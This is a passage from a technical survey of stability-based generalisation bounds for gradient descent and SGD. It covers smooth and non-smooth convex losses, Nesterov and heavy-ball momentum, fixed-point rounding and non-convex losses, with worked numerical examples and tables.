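ε ≤ (2L²/n) × (the sum of the T step sizes).

With a constant step size η, the bound is ε ≤ 2ηL²T/n. It does not depend on the number of parameters, and depends on β only through the limit on the step size. For logistic regression with L = 1 and n = 10,000, one pass with η = 0.01 gives ε ≤ 0.02, and ten passes give ε ≤ 0.2. Step sizes that decay like 1/√t add up to about 2√T, so the bound then grows like √T/n.

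The same argument covers most practical variants of SGD. If SGD shuffles the data and runs through it in order, it uses example i once per pass, so after p = T/n passes the distance is at most 2ηLp, the same bound as before. If each step averages the gradients of b examples, example i is b times as likely to be used but has 1/b of the weight, so the bound doesn't change. Projecting the parameters onto a convex set after each step is also non-expansive. As Feldman and Vondrák point out, the stability bound therefore holds for projected gradient descent with any batch size and any number of passes.

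Returning the mean of w₁, …, w_T instead of w_T helps a little, since it roughly halves the bound on ε. The expected distance after t steps is at most 2ηLt/n, and the mean of these bounds over t = 1, …, T is ηL(T + 1)/n, about half the bound at t = T.

### Strongly convex losses

If each loss is also γ-strongly convex, shared steps pull the two runs together. To see this, write f(w) = h(w) + (γ/2)‖w‖² with γ < β. The remainder h is convex and (β − γ)-smooth, and a gradient step on f equals

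w − η∇f(w) = (1 − ηγ) [w − (η/(1 − ηγ)) ∇h(w)].

The expression in square brackets is a gradient step on h with a slightly larger step size. If η ≤ 1/β, that step size is at most 1/(β − γ), which is within the limit for h, so this step is non-expansive. The full step on the original loss therefore multiplies distances by at most 1 − ηγ.

When SGD draws i, compare the step that the second run takes on z′ᵢ with the step it would have taken on zᵢ. The end points of these two steps are at most 2ηL apart, and the step on zᵢ would have brought the runs closer by the usual factor. Hence

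E[dₜ₊₁] ≤ (1 − ηγ) E[dₜ] + 2ηL/n.

Summing the geometric series gives

ε ≤ (2L²/(γn)) (1 − (1 − ηγ)ᵀ) ≤ 2L²/(γn).

This bound holds for any number of training steps. At each step, the changed example adds at most 2ηL/n to the expected distance, and the shared curvature reduces that distance by a fraction ηγ. The two effects balance at a distance of 2L/(γn). The bound approaches this level after about 1/(ηγ) steps. Before that, it grows almost in proportion to ηT, as in the merely convex case.

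Since a strongly convex loss is Lipschitz only on a bounded region, Hardt and colleagues project the parameters onto a ball and measure L inside it. The projection is unnecessary if the strong convexity comes from a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖². Both runs have the same penalty, so it cancels when we compare two steps from the same point, and L can be the constant of the original loss. The result is ε ≤ 2L²/(λn), the bound derived earlier for the minimiser of the penalised loss, which now holds at every step. For logistic regression with n = 10,000 and λ = 0.001, the minimiser has ε ≤ 0.2, but SGD with η = 1 has ε ≤ 0.02 after 100 steps.

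### Full-batch gradient descent

Full-batch GD makes no random draws and uses example i at every step, with weight 1/n. The training loss is an average of convex, β-smooth functions, so it is itself convex and β-smooth, and a step on it is non-expansive. At any one point, the gradients of the two training losses differ only in the terms for zᵢ and z′ᵢ, a difference of at most 2L/n. Therefore

dₜ₊₁ ≤ dₜ + 2ηL/n, and so ε ≤ 2ηL²T/n.

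Hardt and colleagues noted in 2016 that their recursion could be used in this way, and *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Jin and Yu, 2018) gives the full proof. The bound equals the one for SGD, but the distance is below 2ηLT/n in every run of GD, and only on average over the draws for SGD. *Stability and Generalization of Learning Algorithms that Converge to Global Optima* (2017) proves that in the strongly convex case too, GD has ε ≤ 2L²/(γn).

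Chen and colleagues also show that the convex bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. Suppose w is a single number and the loss is Lw on every example in S. Replacing one example with another whose loss is −Lw lowers the average slope from L to L(n − 2)/n. After T steps from the same start, the two runs of GD are therefore 2ηLT/n apart, and their losses differ by exactly 2ηL²T/n. *Stability of SGD* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) constructs smooth losses for which SGD's stability matches the convex and strongly convex bounds up to constants.

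Linear growth also appeared on real data. Chen and colleagues ran logistic regression with η = 0.1 on 500 records from a breast cancer dataset, then compared this with a run in which one record was changed. They repeated the comparison 50 times. The distance between the runs grew in proportion to T for both GD and SGD with a fixed step size, and more slowly with decaying step sizes.

### Adding the optimisation error

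To find a good stopping point, we also need to know how quickly GD lowers the training loss. Let u be any fixed parameter vector, let g = ∇R̂(wₜ), and suppose η ≤ 1/β.

1. By smoothness, the step from wₜ to wₜ₊₁ lowers the training loss by at least (η/2)‖g‖².
2. By convexity, ⟨g, wₜ − u⟩ ≥ R̂(wₜ) − R̂(u).
3. Expanding the square and using both facts gives
 ‖wₜ₊₁ − u‖² = ‖wₜ − u‖² − 2η⟨g, wₜ − u⟩ + η²‖g‖² ≤ ‖wₜ − u‖² − 2η(R̂(wₜ₊₁) − R̂(u)).
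4. Sum this over the T steps. The squared distances cancel except for the first and last, so the T differences R̂(wₜ) − R̂(u) add up to at most ‖w₀ − u‖²/(2η). The training loss never rises, so the last difference is the smallest and is at most the average.

Therefore R̂(w_T) − R̂(u) ≤ ‖w₀ − u‖²/(2ηT). If u minimises the training loss and lies at distance D from w₀, the optimisation error is at most D²/(2ηT), as the *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* states.

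Sometimes the training loss has no minimiser. In logistic regression, if some w classifies every training example correctly, scaling w up lowers the loss for ever. The proof works for any u, however, so we can use the minimiser w* of the population risk instead and let D be its distance from w₀. Adding the stability bound gives

E R(w_T) − R(w*) ≤ D²/(2ηT) + 2L²ηT/n.

The first term falls as training goes on and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

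ηT = D√n/(2L), where the bound is 2LD/√n.

The table shows the two terms for n = 10,000 and L = D = 1.

| ηT | Optimisation error | Stability | Bound on expected excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 500 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.101 |
| 5,000 | 0.0001 | 1 | 1.0001 |

The bound is smallest at ηT = 50, for example with 50 steps of size 1 or 500 steps of size 0.1. Stopping at ηT = 25 or 100 raises it only from 0.02 to 0.025, so the stopping point doesn't need to be precise. At ηT = 5,000 the bound only guarantees that the excess risk is at most 1. This is vacuous, because an untrained logistic model with all its parameters at zero already has a loss of log 2, about 0.69, on every example.

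Regularised minimisation gave the same value, 2LD/√n, with the penalty λ = 2L/(D√n). The best ηT equals 1/λ, so in these bounds stopping after a training time ηT plays the same role as a penalty of 1/(ηT). Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, also proved a link between the solutions themselves: for convex smooth problems, the paths of GD and of the penalised minimisers differ in norm by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415, and in direction by at most 45 degrees.

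At the best stopping point, ε equals LD/√n, or 0.01 in the example. The 2002 high-probability bound is useless for an ε of this size, but Feldman and Vondrák applied their sharper theorem to GD.

No other iterative method can improve the dependence on n across all such problems. Chen and colleagues show that, for any algorithm at any step, the worst-case ε and the worst-case optimisation error over all convex, β-smooth losses on a domain of size r add up to at least a constant times βr²/√n. A method that lowers the training loss faster must therefore be less stable, and the same trade-off appears with momentum.

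### Many passes with small steps

For SGD the optimisation error has an extra term, because the gradient of a single example is a noisy estimate of the full gradient. With a constant step size and averaged parameters, the classical bound is D²/(2ηT) + ηL²/2. Hardt and colleagues add a stability term of ηL²T/n and choose the best η for each T, which bounds the expected excess risk by

(LD/√n) √((n + 2T)/T).

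With n = 10,000 and L = D = 1, the bound is 0.0173 after one pass and 0.0142 after a hundred, and it approaches 0.0141 as T grows. More passes don't worsen the bound, provided that the step size shrinks to match. The best η falls from about 0.0058 for one pass to 0.00007 for a hundred, while ηT rises only from 58 to 71. The classical guarantee for a single pass, LD/√n = 0.01, is lower than all of these stability bounds.

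SGD also needs less computation. Full-batch GD takes about √n steps and computes n gradients at each. In the example with η = 1, this comes to 500,000 gradients. One pass of SGD computes 10,000 gradients and has a slightly smaller bound.

### Using the bound to decide when to stop

Chen and colleagues suggest stopping when the stability bound and the optimisation error are about equal. This rule needs no held-out data and does not depend on the number of parameters. But it requires L and D, and D is the distance to an unknown minimiser. If the true D is 10 instead of 1, the best training time in the example is ηT = 500, and stopping at 50 gives a bound of 1.01 instead of 0.2. Choosing the stopping time from the loss on held-out examples avoids this problem. The theory explains why an intermediate stopping time can be a good choice, but it is a poor way to choose the exact time.

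A growing upper bound does not prove that longer training makes a model worse. The bound covers the worst dataset and the worst replacement example at once. It also assumes that every changed gradient has the maximum length L and that all the resulting displacements point in the same direction. In simulated logistic regression with 20 parameters and 2,000 examples, Chen and colleagues found that the measured stability levelled off late in the run while the theoretical bound kept growing. Zhang and colleagues also remark that, in practice, test performance does not commonly get worse with more steps.

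The generalisation gap can grow without the model getting worse on new data. Let each example z be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the loss be Lzw for a single parameter w that starts at zero. After T steps of GD, the expected training loss is −ηL²T/n. The population risk is zero for every w, because the positive and negative examples cancel. The expected gap therefore grows without limit as T increases, at half the rate of the stability bound, but only because the training loss falls.

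Whether long training increases the excess risk depends on the problem. Zhang, Teng and Zhang (2023) proved in *Lower Generalization Bounds for GD and SGD in Smooth Stochastic Convex Optimization* that the excess risk is of order 1/(ηT) + ηT/n on some smooth convex problems. Their results also suggest that longer training may not increase it when one parameter vector minimises the loss on every example.

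## Non-smooth losses, momentum and rounded arithmetic

The bound ε ≤ 2ηL²T/n for smooth convex losses, now in textbooks such as *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), holds because a shared step never increases the distance between two runs. Convexity alone does not guarantee this. Corners in the loss, momentum and rounding can each make a shared step increase that distance, and in the worst case ε then grows much faster.

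### Losses with corners

The hinge loss for a single parameter, max{0, 1 − w}, has slope −1 below w = 1 and 0 above it. Suppose η = 0.1, with one run at 0.999 and the other at 1.001. A gradient step moves the first run to 1.099 but doesn't move the second, so the distance between them grows from 0.002 to 0.098. On a smooth loss, the slopes at two such close points would be almost equal. At a corner, the slope jumps by a fixed amount over an arbitrarily small distance, so no finite β exists and no positive step size satisfies η ≤ 2/β.

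With one parameter the damage is limited. The slope of a convex function never decreases as w increases, so a shared step moves the two runs towards each other, possibly past each other, by at most 2ηL. The new distance is therefore at most 2ηL or the old distance, whichever is larger. With many parameters, each step can push the runs apart in a new direction. Convexity still ensures that ⟨∇f(u) − ∇f(v), u − v⟩ ≥ 0, where ∇f at a corner can be the slope of any plane that touches the graph from below. Expanding the squared distance after a shared step then gives

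dₜ₊₁² ≤ dₜ² + η²‖∇f(wₜ) − ∇f(w′ₜ)‖² ≤ dₜ² + 4η²L².

In full-batch GD, the changed example also alters the gradient by up to 2L/n at every step, which adds (4ηL/n)dₜ to the right-hand side. Summing over T steps and solving the resulting quadratic inequality gives

d_T ≤ 2ηL√T + 4ηLT/n.

Bassily, Feldman and colleagues proved this in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*. With L = 1, n = 10,000, η = 0.01 and T = 10,000, the bound is 2.04, compared with 0.02 for a smooth loss. When SGD draws examples independently, the two runs stay identical until it draws the changed example, so the expected distance between them is of order min{1, T/n} ηL√T + ηLT/n.

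Bassily and colleagues also proved matching lower bounds, up to constant factors, for problems with at least min{T, 1/η²} parameters. Their loss is a maximum of linear functions with a corner at the starting point. One run stays at the corner, while in the other the changed example adds a slight slope that pushes the run off it. Each later step is perpendicular to that run's current position, so by Pythagoras' theorem, T steps of length η leave the two runs η√T apart.

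The extra term forces much smaller steps. If D is the distance from the start to the best parameters, the expected excess risk of GD is at most

4L²η√T + 4L²ηT/n + D²/(2ηT) + ηL²/2.

The usual choice η = D/(L√n) with T = n makes the first term 4LD, so the bound is useless. The whole sum is of order LD/√n only if ηT is at least of order √n and η√T is at most of order 1/√n, which requires T to be at least of order n². With n = 10,000 and L = D = 1, 100 million steps of size 0.00000025 give a bound of 0.04. On a smooth loss, 50 steps of size 1 gave a bound of 0.02.

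SGD can still perform well on new data despite these lower bounds on stability. The classical guarantee for a single pass of SGD does not require smoothness, so SGD with the usual step size has excess risk of order LD/√n even though its stability bound is vacuous. On-average stability, a weaker notion, also covers non-smooth losses. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) used it to prove optimal bounds for a family of losses ranging from smooth ones to those with corners, including the hinge loss.

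### Nesterov's method on quadratic losses

Momentum methods add part of the previous displacement to each new step, so a run picks up speed on a steady slope. Nesterov's accelerated method, in its full-batch form, computes

wₜ = vₜ₋₁ − η∇R̂(vₜ₋₁) and vₜ = wₜ + μₜ(wₜ − wₜ₋₁), with μₜ = (t − 1)/(t + 2).

For convex, β-smooth losses and η ≤ 1/β, its optimisation error is of order D²/(ηT²), compared with D²/(ηT) for plain GD.

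In 2018, Chen and colleagues proved that on quadratic losses the method has ε ≤ 4ηL²T²/n. This bound grows faster with T than the one for GD, but the optimisation error also falls faster. With a fixed η, the two terms balance after about n^(1/4) steps, compared with √n for GD, and their sum is of order 1/√n, as for GD. They conjectured that the T²/n rate holds for all smooth convex losses.

To see why quadratic losses are special, consider one parameter and let rₜ be the difference between two runs on the same training loss. It follows the recursion

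rₜ₊₁ = aₜ[(1 + μₜ)rₜ − μₜrₜ₋₁],

where aₜ = 1 − ηhₜ and hₜ is the curvature of the loss between the two runs. A quadratic has the same curvature everywhere, so aₜ is constant, and a small difference then grows at most in proportion to T. Replacing one example creates a new difference of order 1/n at each of the T steps, and together these add up to order T²/n.

### Exponential instability on general smooth losses

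The conjecture is false. Attia and Koren (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Instabilities of Accelerated Gradient Descent* that the difference can grow exponentially when the curvature varies along the run. Suppose μ = 0.9 at every step and aₜ cycles through 1, 1, 0. If η = 1/β, then aₜ = 1 where the loss has no curvature and aₜ = 0 where it has the maximum curvature β. Starting from differences of 1 and then 0, the recursion gives −0.9, −1.71 and 0. The last two values are the starting pair multiplied by −1.71. Each further cycle multiplies the pair by −1.71 again, so the difference exceeds 200 within 30 steps.

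A real loss function must produce this pattern at the points the two runs visit. Attia and Koren built such a function of one parameter, which is straight except for short patches of curvature β that lie exactly between the two runs at chosen steps. Between patches, the run with more momentum pulls ahead. At a patch, the run behind is on a steeper downward slope and gains more momentum, so it later overtakes the other by a larger margin. The distance between the runs at least triples from one patch to the next.

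Changing one training example creates an initial difference of order 1/n. With η = 1/β, ε therefore grows at least like e^(cT)/n for some constant c > 0, with fluctuations, until it reaches L²/(3β). This takes on the order of log n steps. With L = β = η = 1 and n = 10,000, the two runs are at least 1/3 apart after about 140 steps. With plain GD, they would be at most 0.028 apart after the same number of steps.

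In this case, both runs still minimise the training loss and end on a flat stretch at its minimum. Their losses differ only on examples such as one with loss −Lw. The result also concerns the worst dataset, so it does not show that the expected generalisation gap is large.

The growth can occur even under strong convexity, while a run is far from the minimum. *Federated Accelerated Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) proves that on strongly convex, smooth objectives a tiny initial difference between two runs can grow by a factor of 1.02^K over 3K steps. Attia and Koren point out that such differences eventually disappear, because both runs converge to the same minimum. They leave open whether another method can achieve the 1/T² optimisation rate with an ε that grows only polynomially in T.

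### SGD with constant momentum

In practice, people mostly use momentum with SGD and keep the momentum parameter μ fixed. Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, analysed this case for every μ from 0 up to but not including 1. One version they cover is Polyak's heavy-ball method,

mₜ = μmₜ₋₁ + ∇f(wₜ; zᵢ) and wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηmₜ.

They assume that each loss is nonnegative, convex and β-smooth, but not that it is Lipschitz. The step size must satisfy η ≤ (1 − μ)²/(β(1 + μ)(3 − μ)), which is about 0.0025 for μ = 0.9 and β = 1. The squared distance ‖A(S) − A(S⁽ⁱ⁾)‖², averaged over datasets, positions i and the random draws, is then at most

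[2(1 + μ)²/(1 − μ)³ + T/((1 − μ)²n)] × (8eβη²/n) × Σₜ E R̂(wₜ).

The last factor is the expected cumulative training loss, so the bound is smaller for a run that fits its data quickly. A similar bound holds for Nesterov's version with constant μ. With suitable step sizes and at least about n/(1 − μ) steps, both versions have expected excess risk of order 1/√n, the best possible rate in general.

At a fixed η, momentum increases the bound on the distance by a factor of order (1 − μ)^(−3/2), which is about 32 for μ = 0.9. This factor overstates the effect of momentum itself, because momentum also lengthens the effective step, so that each gradient eventually moves the parameters by a total of η/(1 − μ). At equal effective step sizes, momentum increases the contribution of the first term in the square brackets to the distance bound by a factor of about 6 for μ = 0.9, and does not increase the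 contribution of the second.

This result is compatible with the exponential instability above. Lei and colleagues explain that Attia and Koren studied full-batch gradients and the worst dataset, whereas the new bound is for stochastic gradients and an average over datasets. The momentum also differs, since μₜ approaches 1 in Nesterov's schedule, and in that limit the constant-momentum bound would allow only vanishing step sizes.

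Lei and colleagues therefore used a separate argument for schedules that vary over time. It bounds how far a run can move from its starting point. For a fixed step size, this gives an average squared distance of order min{T, n}T²/n times the cumulative training loss. The factor min{T, n}/n reflects how many of the examples SGD has used. In the example with n = 10,000, the full-batch method uses the changed example from the first step, but SGD has at most a 1.4% chance of drawing it within 140 steps. Once T reaches n, min{T, n}/n is 1 and the bound no longer improves with more data, except through the training loss.

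### Parameters on a grid

In fixed-point arithmetic, every parameter is a multiple of some spacing Δ. *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters* (Shin and Park, 2026) analyses GD and SGD when each coordinate of the update η∇f is rounded to the nearest multiple of Δ.

For full-batch GD, rounding can turn a tiny change in the gradient into a change of Δ at every step. Let each example z be 0 or 1, with loss −zLw for a single parameter w. If the training set contains k ones, the exact update is ηLk/n. Take L = 1, η = Δ = 0.01 and n = 10,000. With 5,000 ones the update is 0.005, a tie that rounds to zero, and with 5,001 ones it rounds up to 0.01. After 100 steps the two runs' values of w differ by 1, compared with 0.0001 in exact arithmetic. A larger training set does not prevent this, because for every n some dataset lies at the threshold. Shin and Park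 prove that ε can be of order ΔLT for every n if ηL > Δ/2.

The expected generalisation gap is much smaller, because a random dataset is exactly at the threshold with probability only of order 1/√n. For data with two possible values, the gap is at most 2ηL²T/√n, and some examples have a gap of order ΔLT/√n. The uniform stability bound lacks the 1/√n factor because uniform stability is defined by the worst dataset. The gap is still larger than the order T/n that holds in exact arithmetic.

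SGD behaves better, since most of its steps use the same example in both runs. With one parameter, rounding keeps these shared steps non-expansive when the runs are kΔ apart and η < 2/β.

1. By convexity and smoothness, the exact updates differ by at least 0 and less than 2kΔ, in the direction that brings the runs together.
2. Rounding preserves order and changes each update by at most Δ/2, so the rounded updates differ by at least 0 and less than (2k + 1)Δ.
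3. This difference is a multiple of Δ, so it is at most 2kΔ, and the new distance is at most kΔ.

Then only the changed example can separate the runs, so ε ≤ (2ηL + Δ)LT/n. Shin and Park give a lower bound of the same order when 2ηL exceeds Δ by a constant factor.

This argument fails with two or more parameters because each coordinate is rounded separately. Shin and Park construct a smooth convex loss whose update rounds to zero at the origin. One grid step away in the second coordinate, the first component of the update is just large enough to round to Δ. Both runs start at the origin. One stays there until it draws the changed example, which moves it one grid step in the second coordinate. After that, nearly every step moves it a further Δ along the first coordinate, while the other run never leaves the origin. In exact arithmetic, steps on shared examples could not separate the runs in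 this way.

For T ≤ n, the probability of drawing the changed example early enough is of order T/n, and the distance afterwards is of order ΔT, so ε can be of order Δ²T²/n. The matching upper bound, 8ηL²T²/n, holds for every L-Lipschitz loss, convex or not. Convexity therefore no longer improves the worst-case rate.

Stochastic rounding avoids the fixed threshold. It rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average update exact, so a small change in the gradient changes the rounded value only with small probability. In the one-parameter GD example above, the bound on the expected distance is 0.0034 instead of 1. The price is a dependence on the number of parameters p. For SGD with T ≤ n, the bound on the expected distance is

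8ηLT/n + (T/n)√(2ΔηL√p · T).

Shin and Park show that some dependence on p is unavoidable, because it can appear in the generalisation gap after a single step. If the loss is a sum of functions that each depend on one parameter, shared steps are again non-expansive on average, and the growth in T falls from T^(3/2) to T.

All these results assume exact gradients and a uniform grid. Floating-point numbers have uneven spacing, and low-precision training often keeps a high-precision copy of the parameters, so the bounds do not directly describe such training.

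The table gives each rate without constants, with L, β and Δ held fixed. The rates are for uniform stability, except in the two rows labelled otherwise.

| Case | Stability rate | Known to be tight? |
|---|---|---|
| Corners, full-batch GD | η√T + ηT/n | Yes, with enough parameters |
| Corners, SGD | min{1, T/n} η√T + ηT/n | Yes, with enough parameters |
| Nesterov, full-batch, quadratic loss | ηT²/n | Yes |
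| Nesterov, full-batch, smooth convex loss | e^(cT)/n, up to a constant | Yes for η near 1/β, apart from the value of c; open for much smaller η |
| SGD with constant momentum (average distance, training loss of order 1) | η√(T/n)/(1 − μ)^(3/2) + ηT/((1 − μ)n) | Dependence on μ not settled |
| Rounding to nearest, full-batch GD | T | Yes |
| Rounding to nearest, SGD, one parameter | T/n | Yes |
| Rounding to nearest, SGD, two or more parameters, T ≤ n | T²/n | Yes |
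| Stochastic rounding, SGD, T ≤ n (expected distance, p fixed) | T^(3/2)/n | Not in general; T/n is tight for sums of one-parameter functions |

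## Stability on non-convex losses

On a non-convex loss, such as that of most neural networks, every shared step can push the two runs further apart.

### Exponential growth with a constant step size

For any β-smooth loss, the triangle inequality gives

‖G(u) − G(v)‖ ≤ ‖u − v‖ + η‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖ ≤ (1 + ηβ)‖u − v‖,

where G is a gradient step, as before. The earlier example −(β/2)w² attains this factor exactly.

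With a constant step size, the recursion for SGD becomes

E[dₜ₊₁] ≤ (1 + ηβ) E[dₜ] + 2ηL/n, and so ε ≤ (2L²/(βn)) ((1 + ηβ)ᵀ − 1).

With n = 10,000, L = β = 1 and η = 0.01, the bound exceeds 1 after about 860 steps, which is less than a tenth of one pass over the data. At that point, the bound for convex losses, 2ηL²T/n, is still below 0.002.

Zhang and colleagues show that smoothness alone does not rule out exponential growth. They construct non-convex, β-smooth losses for which SGD with a constant step size has ε ≥ e^(aT/2)/n² for some a > 0 and all T > n. If the loss is also L-Lipschitz, the growth must eventually slow, because each run moves by at most ηL per step and so the distance between the two runs cannot exceed 2ηLT. In the example, this limit is about 17 after 860 steps, which is too large to make the bound useful. The expansion is much weaker in very wide networks, whose losses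 have little negative curvature near the starting point.

### Shrinking steps and the first draw

Hardt and colleagues obtained a useful bound by setting the size of step t to c/t, for a constant c, and using the fact that the two runs stay identical until SGD first draws the changed example. The steps are usually small by then, so the runs can't diverge as much.

Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, and write q = cβ. Choose a cut-off time t₀.

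1. SGD draws the changed example within the first t₀ steps with probability at most t₀/n. In that case the two losses differ by at most 1.
2. Otherwise the runs are identical after t₀ steps. Let Δₜ be their expected distance after t steps in this case. Then Δₜ ≤ (1 + q/t)Δₜ₋₁ + 2cL/(tn).
3. Later steps multiply a difference created at step t by at most (1 + q/(t+1)) ⋯ (1 + q/T), which is at most (T/t)^q. Adding up the contributions from all steps after t₀ gives Δ_T ≤ (2L/(βn))(T/t₀)^q.

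Therefore

ε ≤ t₀/n + (2L²/(βn))(T/t₀)^q.

A later cut-off raises the first term and lowers the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives t₀ = (2cL²)^(1/(q+1)) T^(q/(q+1)). The second term is then 1/q times the first, and so, ignoring the rounding of t₀ to a whole number,

ε ≤ (1 + 1/q) (2cL²)^(1/(q+1)) T^(q/(q+1)) / n.

The original theorem has n − 1 in place of n. The bound hardly grows with T when q is small, but grows almost in proportion to T when q is large. The table shows its value for n = 10,000 and L = β = 1.

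| Steps | Passes | cβ = 1 | cβ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.028 | 0.30 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.089 | 1.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.28 | 12 |

The bound stays below 1 for 1,250 passes when cβ = 1, but for only about 4.5 passes when cβ = 4. The weight decay penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² lowers the bound by replacing β with β − λ in the expansion factor. With c = 4, setting λ = 0.5 reduces the bound after one pass from 0.30 to 0.14.

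The shrinking steps severely limit how far a run can move. The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T is at most 1 + ln T, so after T steps a run is at most cL(1 + ln T) from its starting point. If a good solution lies at distance 10, reaching it takes at least 8,000 steps when cL = 1, and at least e⁹⁹ steps when cL = 0.1. In *Stability and Generalization of Learning Algorithms that Converge to Global Optima*, Charles and Papailiopoulos also warn that these step sizes may require exponentially many steps to approach a stationary point.

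A practitioner who uses steps of size c/t knows c, T and n, but not L and β, which are maxima over all parameters and examples. The theorem is still the standard reference result. *A Survey of Optimization Methods for Training DL Models* (2025) presents it as the non-convex guarantee for SGD, and *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) restates it in its review of stability.

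### Why the rate cannot be improved in general

A one-parameter example shows that the growth rate T^(q/(q+1))/n is the best possible under these assumptions. Let L = β = c = 1, so q = 1, and start both runs at w = 0. Every shared example has the same loss, which equals 1 − w²/2 for |w| ≤ 1, (2 − |w|)²/2 for 1 < |w| ≤ 2, and 0 beyond that. This loss peaks at w = 0 and falls to 0 on both sides. The one example that differs between the runs has loss h(w) in the first run and 1 − h(w) in the second. The function h rises smoothly from 0 at w = −1 to 1 at w = 1, with slope 1 − |w|, and is constant outside that range.

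Both runs stay on the ridge until SGD draws the changed example at some step t, which moves one run to −1/t and the other to 1/t. Each later step s uses the same example in both runs and multiplies both positions by 1 + 1/s until they pass −1 and 1. In a single shuffled pass over 10,000 examples, they get that far if t ≤ 99, which has probability 99/10,000. The runs then end in different valleys, and their losses under h differ by 1. Hence ε ≥ 99/10,000 ≈ 0.01, compared with the upper bound of 0.028. For other fixed values of q, the same construction matches the order of the upper bound as long as that bound is below 1.

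Zhang and colleagues state a smaller upper bound, 2L²T^q/n^(1+q), for shuffled data and T > n. In the example just after one pass, this bound would be 0.0002, about 50 times less than the actual value of ε. Their proof mishandles runs that first draw the changed training example at step t. It applies a distance bound that is valid only for runs that have not yet drawn that training example, so it omits the initial jump of up to 2cL/t. Their version for independent draws and their data-dependent versions build on the same argument. Their lower bound of order T^q/n^(1+q) is consistent with the example but weaker.

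### Early experiments on neural networks

Hardt and colleagues also measured stability in neural networks in use in 2016. They trained convolutional networks on the image collections MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and a recurrent network on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. For each network they made two training sets that differed in one randomly chosen example, trained the network on each with the same random seed, and recorded the distance between the two sets of parameters every 100 steps.

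The distance between the two runs grew more slowly than linearly, even where the theory allowed exponential growth. On CIFAR-10 the step size was constant, so the c/t theorem did not apply, yet halving the step size roughly halved the generalisation gap. The distance and the gap often rose together. On ImageNet, the runs separated much faster when the changed example came at the start of each pass instead of the end, in line with the first-draw argument. Model size affected the gap much less than step size did.

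These experiments used random replacements on ordinary data, so they do not contradict the worst-case example. They suggest that a realistic bound should use information about the data and the region the run visits.

### Curvature at the starting point

Kuzborskij and Lampert (2017), in *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, replaced the global constant β with a quantity κ that depends mainly on the curvature where training begins. They assume that the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, changes by at most ρ times the distance moved. A run with very small steps stays near its starting point w₀, so the curvature it meets is close to the curvature there. Up to logarithmic factors, κ is the smaller of β and

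E‖∇²f(w₀; z)‖ + ρ(cσ + √(c(R(w₀) − R*))),

where σ² bounds the variance of the gradient on a single example and R* is the lowest population risk. For losses between 0 and 1 and a single shuffled pass, the on-average stability is at most

(1/n)(1 + 1/(cκ)) (2cL²)^(1/(1+cκ)) (T · E R(w_T))^(cκ/(1+cκ)).

This bound has the same form as that of Hardt and colleagues, with κ in place of β and an extra factor that depends on the expected population risk. The risk appears because an early draw of the changed example now contributes the average loss to the bound, instead of the maximum loss of 1. If cκ = 1 and the expected risk is 0.01, this factor reduces the bound tenfold. When the training loss is close to zero, one pass gives a generalisation gap of order 1/n.

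Kuzborskij and Lampert tested the formula on MNIST with a convolutional network of 18,000 parameters. Its values were about a tenth of the worst-case bound, and smaller still when training began from a partly trained network. They estimated the constants from the largest gradients and Hessians seen during training, which gave L ≈ 79, β ≈ 1,692 and ρ ≈ 3,824. Such estimates can be too low, because the true constants must also hold for parameters that training never reached.

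More seriously, the theorem requires c ≤ 1/(4(2β ln T)²), which is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the estimated β and 1,000 steps. The experiment used c = 0.001, so the computed values do not guarantee anything about the trained network. Steps small enough to satisfy the theorem would move the parameters by less than a millionth in total.

A practitioner can estimate the curvature at w₀ without forming the whole Hessian, but estimating the population risk takes held-out data, which they could use to measure the generalisation gap directly. The formula is more promising for comparing starting points. Kuzborskij and Lampert suggest choosing, from several models trained on other tasks, one with low loss and low curvature on the new task, but they left experiments on this to future work.

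### Losses whose stationary points are all minima

Charles and Papailiopoulos took a different approach, which requires no particular step size. They assume the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which states that for some ν > 0 and every w,

½‖∇R̂(w)‖² ≥ ν(R̂(w) − min R̂).

A loss can satisfy this condition without being convex, but each of its stationary points must be a global minimum. The condition also implies that the distance from w to the nearest minimiser is at most ‖∇R̂(w)‖/ν.

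Suppose that the training losses for S and S⁽ⁱ⁾ each have exactly one minimiser. At the minimiser for S⁽ⁱ⁾, the gradient of the training loss for S has length at most 2L/n, because the two training losses differ in only one example. The minimisers are therefore at most 2L/(νn) apart. A run whose optimisation error is e lies within √(2e/ν) of its minimiser, and so

ε ≤ 2L²/(νn) + 2L√(2e/ν).

Longer training improves this bound because it reduces e. Under the PL condition, full-batch GD reduces e geometrically, so the second term becomes as small as the first after about (β/ν) log n steps. With L = 1, ν = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the first term is 0.002.

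Charles and Papailiopoulos call the assumption on the minimisers "extremely strict", and it generally fails for losses with infinitely many minimisers, as in large neural networks. They avoid it with a weaker notion of stability, the average change in the loss on a training example when that example is deleted. This gives a weaker high-probability guarantee. In the same example, with losses between 0 and 1, the guarantee even for an exact minimiser is only that the gap is at most 0.49 with 95% confidence.

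The PL condition holds for least squares and, almost everywhere, for some single-layer networks with leaky activations. It also holds for deep networks of purely linear layers, in regions where every layer's output is at least τ times as long as its input. But the constant ν for such a network of depth ℓ is proportional to ℓτ^(2ℓ−2). With τ = 0.5, the constant for ten layers is about 1/26,000 of the constant for one layer. Sampling a few points is not enough to compute ν for an ordinary network, because the inequality must hold throughout the region and for every training set.

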